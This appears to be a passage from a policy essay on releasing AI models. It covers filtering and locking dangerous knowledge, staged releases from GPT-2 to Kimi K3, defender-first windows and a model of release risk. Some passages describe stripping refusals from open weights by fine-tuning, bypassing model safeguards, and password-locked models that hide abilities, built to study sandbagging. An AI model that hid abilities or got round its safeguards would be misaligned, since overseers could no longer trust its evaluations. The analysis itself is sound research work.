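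In their best-known result, Rathi and Radford report that token filtering slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold in their largest model, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. A model trained on unfiltered text needs only a seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text equally well. The figure describes how little the filtered model knows before anyone tampers with it, so it does not imply that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much effort. In Glarou and Jaggi's test, token filtering only about doubled the retraining needed at the largest model size. In their own attack, Rathi and Radford found token filtering ten times as robust as an unlearning method.

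### Secret keys and trusted hardware

Some people have a good reason to use a model's dangerous abilities, so a developer might prefer to lock them instead of removing them. One way is to train the model to perform badly unless the request contains a password. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built such "password-locked" models in 2024 to study how well testers can uncover hidden abilities. The password controls the model's behaviour but leaves the ability in the weights, and fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to bring it back in full without the password. Sometimes this also unlocked abilities hidden behind other passwords.

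Encrypting the weights is much stronger protection against someone without the key, who can't use the file. But an approved user needs the key to run the model, so, like the owner of a DVD player, they have both the encrypted file and the means to unlock it. If one of these users passes on the unlocked weights, as happened with LLaMA after Meta gave it to approved researchers, anyone who receives them can use them without a key.

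Trusted hardware is meant to keep the key from the user. The processor decrypts the weights only in a protected area that its owner cannot normally read, and it can prove to the developer that it is running approved software. The developer could also require the hardware to renew its permission every month, which would restore some ability to recall the model. This arrangement resembles hosted access on the customer's premises, and it removes much of what people want from open weights, such as the freedom to inspect and change the model.

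The owner of the hardware still has physical possession of it and as much time as they like to attack it. In 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors. An attacker who recovers the weights from one machine can run them on any other. Even if the weights stay protected, the owner can collect the model's answers and train another model on them.

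A developer can also withhold part of the model. Maiwald and colleagues describe training methods that concentrate knowledge of a dangerous subject in a small part of the weights. The developer can remove that part before publication and offer the complete model only to trusted users. The published copy then has no hidden ability that a password or a few examples could reveal. The user would have to teach it the subject again, so the protection probably lasts about as long as that of a filtered model.

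### Licence terms

Developers can also forbid uses they cannot prevent. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibit military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a chatbot for military purposes on one of these models. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the model away from the researchers. *Beyond the Binary* cites the allegation as an example of how hard such terms are to enforce.

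To enforce a licence, a developer has to learn of the breach, find out who is responsible, and win in a court that the user has to obey. Someone who runs a model on their own computer doesn't have to tell anyone, and a Chinese military institute has little to fear from an American court. Someone prepared to commit a serious crime with the model is unlikely to worry about breaching a contract. Licences are therefore least effective against the users developers most want to stop. They work best against established companies, which have assets and a reputation to lose, and can stop them from selling a forbidden service.

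### Whether removable limits deter casual misuse

Defenders of such limits usually argue that most people never remove them. Fine-tuning takes some skill and a suitable computer, and someone who asks for something dangerous on impulse may give up at the first refusal. Restoring filtered knowledge is harder, because the attacker also has to find the right material. Wallace and colleagues thought assembling some of their biology data required more expertise than a novice would have. This favours filtering, since novices are the people a capable model would help most.

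Once one person has removed a model's refusals and published the result, everyone else can download it. Casper and colleagues already count thousands of such models. Refusals may therefore protect against casual misuse only until the first altered copy appears and people hear about it.

Filtering out dangerous knowledge probably works better than training a model to refuse when users can alter and share their copies. Many people want a model that never refuses, often for harmless reasons such as writing violent fiction, and a criminal can use the same altered copy they do. Far fewer people want a model with its knowledge of dangerous viruses restored, so fewer are likely to make one and share it. This is a guess about demand, and a single published copy would prove it wrong.

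Studios kept using DVD encryption after it was broken in 1999, and DVD sales kept growing for several years, because a studio makes money as long as most customers pay. This suggests that a limit that stops most people is also useful against harms that add up from many small cases, such as harassment or crude fraud. It is much less useful against a biological weapon, where one determined user could cause most of the damage. Filtering is cheap enough that developers may as well do it in either case, but a limit that costs $100 to remove is a poor reason to publish a model that would be too dangerous to publish without it.

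## Releasing software in stages

A developer who is unsure whether a model is safe to publish can use a staged release, widening access in steps and leaving time between them to learn from the last one or prepare for the next. The steps can differ in model size (a small version before the large one), features, audience (a few chosen organisations before the public) or form of access. In 2022, for example, OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 through its own website, and about seven months later let other companies' programs use it.

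A developer can withdraw access to software it hosts, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. If a staged release ends with the software being available to download, most of the value of staging therefore has to come from what people learn or fix before then.

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuse the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.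 It called this decision an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could build their own copy, but expected its approach to limit how many did so at first and to allow more time for discussion.

At this point OpenAI had no schedule of stages and had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release in May, when it published a second size and began sharing the two largest with selected research partners. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the last release to 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. The table lists the four sizes. Its last column comes from a Cornell University survey, reported by OpenAI, in which people scored the credibility of each version's text.

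| Parameters | Weights published | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | 8% | Not reported |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 23% | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 50% | 6.72 |
| 1,558 million | November 2019 | 100% | 6.91 |

Four research organisations studied the models between stages. In an earlier Cornell study, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the samples by hand, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and generated propaganda for each ideology. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software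 could still recognise text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2.

OpenAI built its own detector, which recognised about 95 percent of the largest model's text. OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. If 100 out of 10,000 posts are machine-written, a detector that is wrong 5 percent of the time about both kinds of post would catch 95 of the machine-written ones but also falsely flag 495 that people wrote.

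By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several developers followed OpenAI's example and limited their releases. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first held back the large versions of Grover, a model similar to GPT-2, and AI21 Labs published only a small version of its model. Connor Leahy, who had independently built a copy of GPT-2, decided not to publish it. In *Addendum*, Leahy reasons that even an imperfect copy could save someone computing power in building a better model.

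But that same August, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling decided otherwise and published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. It predicted text about as well as the original on most tests. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They had adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data from links that Reddit users had recommended. This one release meant that OpenAI kept a model of this size off the public internet for about six months, not the full 264 days.

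### What OpenAI and its critics concluded

By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. That could be because the delay helped, because the model wasn't good enough to be worth misusing, or because people misused it without anyone noticing. A spammer who runs a downloaded copy leaves no record with the developer, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

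It is also unclear what would have stopped the next stage. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan to release the largest one, but it did not specify how much misuse would be enough. The partners then confirmed two of the fears, finding that readers thought the text was convincing and that extremists could adapt the model, but OpenAI still released the largest model.

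One reason OpenAI gave for publishing the largest version of GPT-2 in November was that its text scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility than the previous version's. This is a weak argument for publishing, because small increases add up, and the total rise since the May version was 0.84 points. A better reason was that other developers had published larger models since August, so holding GPT-2 back would have achieved little. OpenAI says it still kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete test case of staged release.

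Staging by size also faces Shevlane's objection that the smaller models were worse at nearly everything, including helping with grammar as well as writing fake news. One could reply that the small model was meant to show what people would do with the large one, not to separate good uses from bad. But it can show this only for misuse that is already worthwhile with the small model. If propagandists need a full page of coherent text and the small model can write only two good sentences, the fact that they ignore it is weak evidence of what they will do with its successor.

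Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the initial reaction of academics in language processing as largely negative. Some said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity. Hugh Zhang made a more substantial case in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as the atom bomb, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. People who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool, whereas knowing that bombs exist does not protect anyone from them. Zhang therefore argued that making a deceptive technology widely known protects people better than keeping it secret. Zhang accepted a small delay for especially dangerous deceptive technologies, and urged OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one of them.

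The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* disagreed with Zhang, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media. Zhang's argument also seems too optimistic about phishing, which still works after decades of warnings. It doesn't apply to hacking tools, because a vulnerable server stays vulnerable no matter how well informed its owner is.

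Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, since large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might be useful as a precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, also defended it as a precedent, arguing that if researchers ever build much more powerful systems, they will need past examples of how to handle them.

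*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) notes that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for around $20. Looking back, Clark compared forecasts like OpenAI's to those of a trader who is right about the market's direction but wrong about the timing. That seems fair. OpenAI's fears about synthetic text were reasonable, but GPT-2 was probably too weak and too easy to copy for delaying its release to prevent much harm.

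### From closed to open in steps

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, later described staged release as one of six levels of access to a model in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). More open levels make a system easier for outsiders to study and harder for its developer to control.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example, by its original release |
|---|---|---|
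| Fully closed | Nothing, and perhaps no news that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface for requests and answers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

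Staged release doesn't quite fit in this list, because it is a way of moving between levels of access rather than a level itself. In 2022, for example, Stability AI planned to move its image generator Stable Diffusion from hosted access to published weights, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release. A leak like this starts the last stage before the developer chooses to. Solaiman concludes that developers need to prevent leaks during a staged release.

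As a middle option between hosting a model and publishing it, a developer could let only verified people download it. The developer would know who had a copy, and researchers could study the weights directly. Solaiman considers this restriction an obstacle to wider access, but an unreliable one, because researchers share things within their own circles and the developer cannot monitor what they do with the file. LLaMA, which was released this way, leaked weeks after Solaiman's paper appeared. A developer could mark each copy to trace a leak, which might make recipients more careful but would not bring the file back. If a model would be dangerous in public, it is therefore safest to assume that allowing verified downloads will eventually make it public, at a time the developer cannot predict.

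*Beyond the Binary* proposes releasing open-weight models in tiers, with developers widening access only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Its examples show that a common standard would matter because one company can publish, with little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous. Outsiders also often cannot check whether a company followed its own safety framework.

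Someone also has to decide which people and organisations get early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests giving this decision to a neutral "staged release board". The board could pick testers the developer would not have thought of. It would also protect testers who publish unflattering results, since their access to the next model would not depend on the developer's goodwill.

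### Mythos Preview and Kimi K3

In 2026, Anthropic staged a release by audience, and Moonshot staged one by form of access. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview first to the members of Project Glasswing. This was a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a system before the public does. According to Commey, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July, offered it as a hosted service the same day, and published the weights on 27 July.

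Anthropic made a wider release depend on better safeguards instead of a date. The public model, Claude Fable 5, followed in June, but Anthropic had to withdraw it until July after outside researchers got around its safeguards. Anthropic could withdraw it only because it was hosted. OpenAI learned nothing in 2019 that led it to reverse a stage. In October Anthropic moved the original defenders into its most restricted user tier, so the first stage became permanent for them.

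Access controls also failed in the first stage, when contractors got into Mythos Preview without authorization in April. But Anthropic could revoke their access, which Stability AI could not do after its leak.

The number of defenders who joined doesn't show how much they repaired during the window, since a member may have found hundreds of flaws and fixed few of them. Commey argues that developers should record how many defenders had access and how long they took to put protections in place. Without such records, nobody can tell whether privileged access gave defenders a real head start or never protected anyone.

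Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days before releasing the weights and giving up control of the model, which gave it time to notice faults and obvious misuse. Solaiman thinks substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks and sometimes years, so eleven days is short by that standard. It is also too short for most organisations to repair anything the model might help attack. Commey's account of the release gives dates and hardware guidance but no test result that would have led Moonshot to withhold the weights. After 27 July, a finding such as the government evaluators' that K3's safeguards were weak could change what Moonshot did with its next model but not with K3.

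The hardware requirements added something like an extra stage that the release dates don't show. Moonshot recommended running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, so a small hospital could download the model in July without being able to use it. Commey therefore suggests recording four dates for every model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the point at which a particular group can run it. The last date may come much later for a small organisation than for a state, but a cloud company with enough chips can shorten the delay considerably by offering the model to everyone else.

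A developer can also learn much of what it needs to know before any public stage. OpenAI published gpt-oss the same day it announced the model, but only after running worst-case fine-tuning tests that could have stopped the release. A public hosted stage also shows what happens when thousands of strangers try things the company's own testers did not think of.

### Embargoes on software flaws

The defender-first window resembles an older practice in computer security, in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, waits for a fix and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days. The wait protects users if the fix reaches them before an attacker discovers the flaw independently. In Commey's comparison, an attacker getting a comparable model elsewhere corresponds to discovering the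 flaw independently, and the protections that selected defenders put in place correspond to the fix. A window is more likely to succeed if those protections are in place before attackers get such a model.

Embargoes can fail in ways that also threaten a defender-first window. In June 2017 Google researchers told chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that affected most modern processors. The companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018, but the news came out on 3 January, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and worked out roughly what was happening. The largest cloud companies had been preparing for months, while many smaller ones learned of the flaws when the public did. Telling more companies in advance would have protected more customers, but would probably also have made an earlier leak more likely.

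The comparison is weaker when the withheld item is a general tool. A flaw affects particular products, so it is fairly clear who has to fix it and when they have finished. A model that finds flaws can search almost any program, so there is no complete list of the people who need it. They will also never finish repairing everything it could find, because programmers write new code every day.

Once most users have installed a fix, the details of a flaw are worth little to an attacker. This can take a while, and many computers were still unpatched when WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft released its fix. Delaying a hacking model's public release for a year of defensive use doesn't reduce its potential for harm in the same way, because the model can still find flaws in the next year's software. Defenders can use it for that too, so publication need not favour attackers.

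Companies given early access to a hacking model in a defender-first window need more supervision than recipients of an ordinary embargo. An embargo can rely largely on self-interest, because a software maker learns how to attack its own product and wants to protect it. A company with a hacking model can also use it to attack competitors, so a defender-first window needs identity checks, records and a way to withdraw access.

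When defenders get a tool before its general release, each serious flaw they find in somebody else's software also leads to an ordinary embargo. If models find flaws faster than programmers can check and fix them, the delay comes from repair rather than discovery. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives such AI-assisted findings, verifies them and passes the most urgent to government and critical infrastructure defenders. According to Commey, the White House said that this work had begun but not how quickly anyone repairs the flaws.

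The 90-day disclosure deadline exists mainly to pressure a software maker that might otherwise leave its customers exposed, whereas a deadline for publishing a model pressures the defenders, many of whom may not have the staff to work faster. But without any deadline, a developer that earns money from restricted access has little reason to end it.

Commey would tie the end of the window to milestones, such as tested fixes, protected systems, coverage of widely used open-source components, and help for organisations that could not manage alone. The developer would review the decision if a foreign rival published a comparable model, if running costs fell sharply, or if the promised protections did not arrive. Milestones may never be met, while the fixed date that Zhang wanted from OpenAI can arrive before the repairs are done. A date is probably good enough for a wider hosted release, since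 the developer can still reverse a mistake. Waiting for the milestones makes more sense before publishing weights.

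## Whether restriction buys time, and for whom

A developer who holds back a model gives defenders extra time only if attackers cannot get something equally good elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) therefore argues for judging the publication of a model's weights by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and older tools such as web search. For example, publishing a language model that gives accurate information about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic adds little risk if the same information is already on the internet.

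### Measuring against what people already have

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models. The analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes how serious it is without open-weight models and how society already defends against it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open-weight models make the threat worse, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of the studies left steps incomplete. Those six studies may still be right, but on their own they do not show that open-weight models increased the risk.

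In early 2024, whether restriction bought time depended heavily on the kind of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could fine-tune open-weight image generators to depict a particular person, and many of these programs ran on a phone or laptop. They found low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open-weight model, and attackers had used other automated tools for years. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Open-weight models can now write working exploits, so the 2024 estimate is no longer enough to judge the risk.

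Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk is only part of a release decision, because it leaves out the benefits of publishing and the downsides of withholding. The baseline for marginal risk also rises whenever somebody publishes a stronger model, so Wallace and colleagues warned against judging a release by marginal risk alone.

### How far open-weight models trail

The most common way to estimate how soon a substitute will appear is to measure the lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February,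 and got as far into the networks as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a newer estimate for a newer model. It reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI, the research group where Barry works, uses its own index of cyber ability, so the two estimates do not show whether the lag has grown since July.

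The lag is shorter on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on questions from public benchmarks.

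A short general lag can hide a long one in hacking. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its own choice, in any of 41 exploit tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in 20 on average. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

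None of these figures measures how long a particular attacker has to wait. An attacker who steals an account or distills a hosted model may have the capability months before an open-weight model matches it, while one without enough computing power may have to wait longer. The lag also starts from a closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

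### Two groups with different waiting times

Commey's paper separately models how long attackers and defenders take to find a substitute for an AI model that its developer keeps under controlled access. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and rich criminal groups, find one at a constant rate λS, and ordinary defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer programmers, find one at a constant rate λD. A group with rate λ waits 1/λ years on average, and its chance of still having no substitute after t years is exp(−λt). If there are several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft, distillation and a foreign release, their rates add.

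If the developer publishes the weights instead, both groups have the capability immediately. Publication therefore adds to a group's capability only if the group would otherwise still be waiting. If the capability is worth q to a group, publication adds q·exp(−λt) to its expected capability at time t. The table shows this increase at t = 1 year, with q = 1 for both groups in the first two rows.

| Case | λS | λD | Added for adversaries | Added for defenders |
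|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries find substitutes faster | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Adversaries are faster, and the capability is five times as useful to them | 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

With the rates in the first row, adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders about 1.43. After a year, 61 percent of adversaries would have found one, compared with 50 percent of defenders, so withholding the model hurts defenders more. In the second row, most defenders already have a substitute, and publication mainly helps adversaries. In the third row, adversaries again find substitutes faster than defenders, but they gain more from publication because they can do more with the capability. Commey chose all these numbers to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data.

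Z.ai thinks the real world resembles the first row. Baptista and Chen report that when the company announced GLM-5.3 in August, it argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools, instead of leaving them to a few closed-model companies. Hedlin (2026) makes a similar argument about countries in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, saying that if American companies stopped publishing weights, Chinese open-weight models would continue to spread and malicious users could download those.

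But defenders could also download the Chinese models. Commey's calculation assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently, whereas an open-weight release becomes available to both on the same day. If such releases are the main source of substitutes, λS and λD differ mostly because adversaries and defenders differ in skill and computing power. A criminal group with a few good programmers and a rented server may start using the new model within days, while a hospital may need months to get approval, buy equipment and find somebody to run it.

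The constant rate also poorly describes the wait for the next open-weight model. With an average wait of 5.5 months, the middle of AISI's range, a constant rate implies that adversaries have a 17 percent chance of getting a substitute within the first month and an 11 percent chance of still waiting after a year. The measured lags suggest that open-weight substitutes rarely appear in the first month and usually do within a year. A constant rate is more suitable for theft, which could happen at any time.

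### When a defender-first window works

For a defender-first window to give a real head start, the selected defenders have to put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the model. If defenders do this at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

μ/(μ+λS) · (1 − exp(−(μ+λS)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries when there is no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes within the window.

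Suppose defenders take two years on average to put protections in place (μ = 0.5) and adversaries find a substitute in three months (λS = 4). A one-year window then has only a 0.11 probability of working, and extending it indefinitely would barely help. If defenders instead need about five months (μ = 2.5) and adversaries about a year (λS = 0.95), a half-year window has about a 0.60 probability of working. Doubling the window to a year raises the probability to 0.70, but no extension can raise it above 0.72. Beyond a certain point, putting protections in place faster helps more than lengthening the window.

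Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for just two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, and give access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At the more favourable of these two pairs of rates, a two-week window would work about 9 percent of the time.

The result also depends on how much adversaries' waiting times vary. Suppose μ is still 2.5, the window is still half a year, and adversaries wait 5.5 months on average. With Commey's constant rate, the window works 48 percent of the time. If every adversary waits exactly 5.5 months, because that is when the next open-weight model comes out, it works 68 percent of the time. The formula may therefore give too low a value for windows that delay attackers who depend on open-weight releases.

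Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a real test. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the project's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious users had access to a similar model. They consider GLM-5.3 such a model, so the head start lasted about five months at most. They wrote this for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restriction worked, and their count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how many were repaired.

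A fix protects nobody until users install it. Until then, it can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, and eight more from 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to produce working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In the formula, μ should therefore measure the time until users have installed a fix, which can be much longer than the time needed to write it.

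People disagree about which side adapts faster. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. Papadatos, a critic, called his claim overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. They could both be right, because a good defence can be easy to copy and still slow to install. In October 2026, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures strained emergency response teams. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took this as a sign that the system was working, because more people and resources were going into repairs.

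### Casual attackers and losses that nobody can reverse

Commey treats opportunistic attackers separately from sophisticated ones. Opportunistic attackers would misuse a capable model if it were easy to get but would not steal one, distill one or pay an intermediary. Their rate of finding a substitute is close to zero, so publication gives them almost the full value of the capability. With the rates in the first row of the table above, publication adds 0.50 for defenders after a year, 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries and nearly 1 for opportunistic attackers.

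How much the last number matters depends on how much harm opportunistic attackers can do. Suppose a unit of capability does as much harm with a sophisticated adversary as it prevents with a defender. Defenders then have a net advantage of 0.11 over sophisticated adversaries, and publication is beneficial only if a unit does less than about a ninth as much harm with opportunistic attackers. That may be true of hacking that still takes skill, but it is less likely to be true of sexual images made without consent, because making them with the program takes almost no skill.

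Irreversibility can also change the result. Nobody can recall published weights, so Commey subtracts a one-time expected loss when they are released. Controlled access can cause large losses too, for example if an attacker compromises a provider that many defenders depend on.

If the most dangerous adversary already has an equivalent model, withholding another one does not reduce that adversary's capability, and defenders may lose a useful tool. Even then, publication is the better choice only if the yearly gain from defence and other benefits, minus the yearly harm from additional casual misuse, is large enough to make up for the one-time loss. At Commey's discount rate of 35 percent a year, a one-time loss of 1 requires a net gain of more than 0.35 every year.

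### Comparing four release policies

Commey combines all this to compare four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by publication, immediate publication of weights with default safeguards, and immediate publication with minimal restrictions. Each policy's score is its benefits minus its harms, with later years counting for less. Commey then repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the substitution rates, the amount of casual misuse and the irreversible loss. The table gives the scores for Commey's baseline inputs and the share of combinations in which each policy scored highest, first for the main ranges of the inputs and then for wider ones.

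| Policy | Baseline score | Best, main ranges | Best, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares count the combinations Commey chose to test and don't measure how likely those combinations are. Safeguarded weights, for example, came out best in 43.6 percent of them. With narrower ranges, controlled access came out best in only 7.7 percent of cases and minimal restrictions in 0.5 percent. An analyst could therefore make controlled access look like a rare exception or nearly as good as safeguarded weights just by changing the ranges. Many of the results were also close. The defender-first window came out best in 642 cases, but it led by less than 0.01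 in 118 of them.

Faster adversaries make controlled access less attractive. It comes out best in 25.3 percent of the quarter of cases where adversaries are slowest relative to defenders, but in only 12.9 percent of the quarter where they are fastest. Casual misuse has a larger effect. Controlled access comes out best in 2.5 percent of cases when there is little casual misuse and in 38.2 percent when there is a lot. This share also falls from 31.5 to 6.5 percent as the assumed general benefits of wider access rise.

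The baseline inputs favour publication. General benefits are 0.34 a year for safeguarded weights and 0.08 for controlled access. The baseline also assumes that published weights reach over five times more of the defensive community than controlled access does, and this ratio stays the same in all 2,048 combinations. The high share for safeguarded weights is therefore less convincing if most small organisations would never run their own model, or if providers could admit many more defenders to hosted access.

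Commey also compares weights with safeguards to weights without them. The comparison assumes that sophisticated users can remove the safeguards, so the safeguards deter only casual misuse, and that they also hinder legitimate defensive work. In the baseline, they deter 62 percent of casual misuse and reduce the value of defensive use by 13 percent. In a simplified version of the calculation, if a unit of defensive capability prevents one unit of harm, safeguards with that 13 percent reduction are worth having as long as they deter at least about a third of casual misuse.

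It is unclear whether current safeguards deter much misuse. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The tests did not measure how many people would give up at the first refusal, or how many would download a copy that someone else had modified not to refuse.

### What nobody has measured

The estimates of the lag compare release dates, so they do not supply the rates that Commey's calculation needs. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

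1. how long sophisticated attackers take to obtain an adequate substitute by any route;
2. how long different kinds of defenders take to obtain one they can legally use, and what it costs them;
3. how long it takes to get from access to a model to tested protection that is in use;
4. how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
5. how much additional defence comes from wider participation, and whether a capability is cheaper to turn into attack or protection;
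6. how often providers' controls block legitimate defenders, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

Some of these would be fairly easy to measure. Providers can count how many approved defenders they refuse and how long exceptions take, and software makers can often see how quickly users install a fix. The lag also gives a rough upper limit on how long attackers with enough computing power have to wait, provided that developers keep publishing weights. The number of attackers who would need a public release is much harder to estimate. Most of them have no reason to reveal themselves until the weights are public, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

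## Laws on who may have software, from encryption to AI models

In the release policies compared so far, the developer decides who gets the software, but a government can also decide by law. The United States tried this with encryption in the 1990s, long enough ago to see how it turned out.

### Encryption, 1991 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It was long a tool of armies and diplomats, and American law still classed it as a munition, like tanks and missiles, when home computers made it useful to everyone. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States, but a company needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA, to sell a strong encryption program abroad.

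In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email and files. He gave it away, others posted it online, and copies soon reached other countries. Volunteers in several countries helped write the next version and released it outside the United States in 1992, so nobody had to export it. Customs agents investigated Zimmermann for three years, until prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was offering PGP online to anyone who declared that they were in the United States or Canada. Its press had also printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally mail to Europe and scan.

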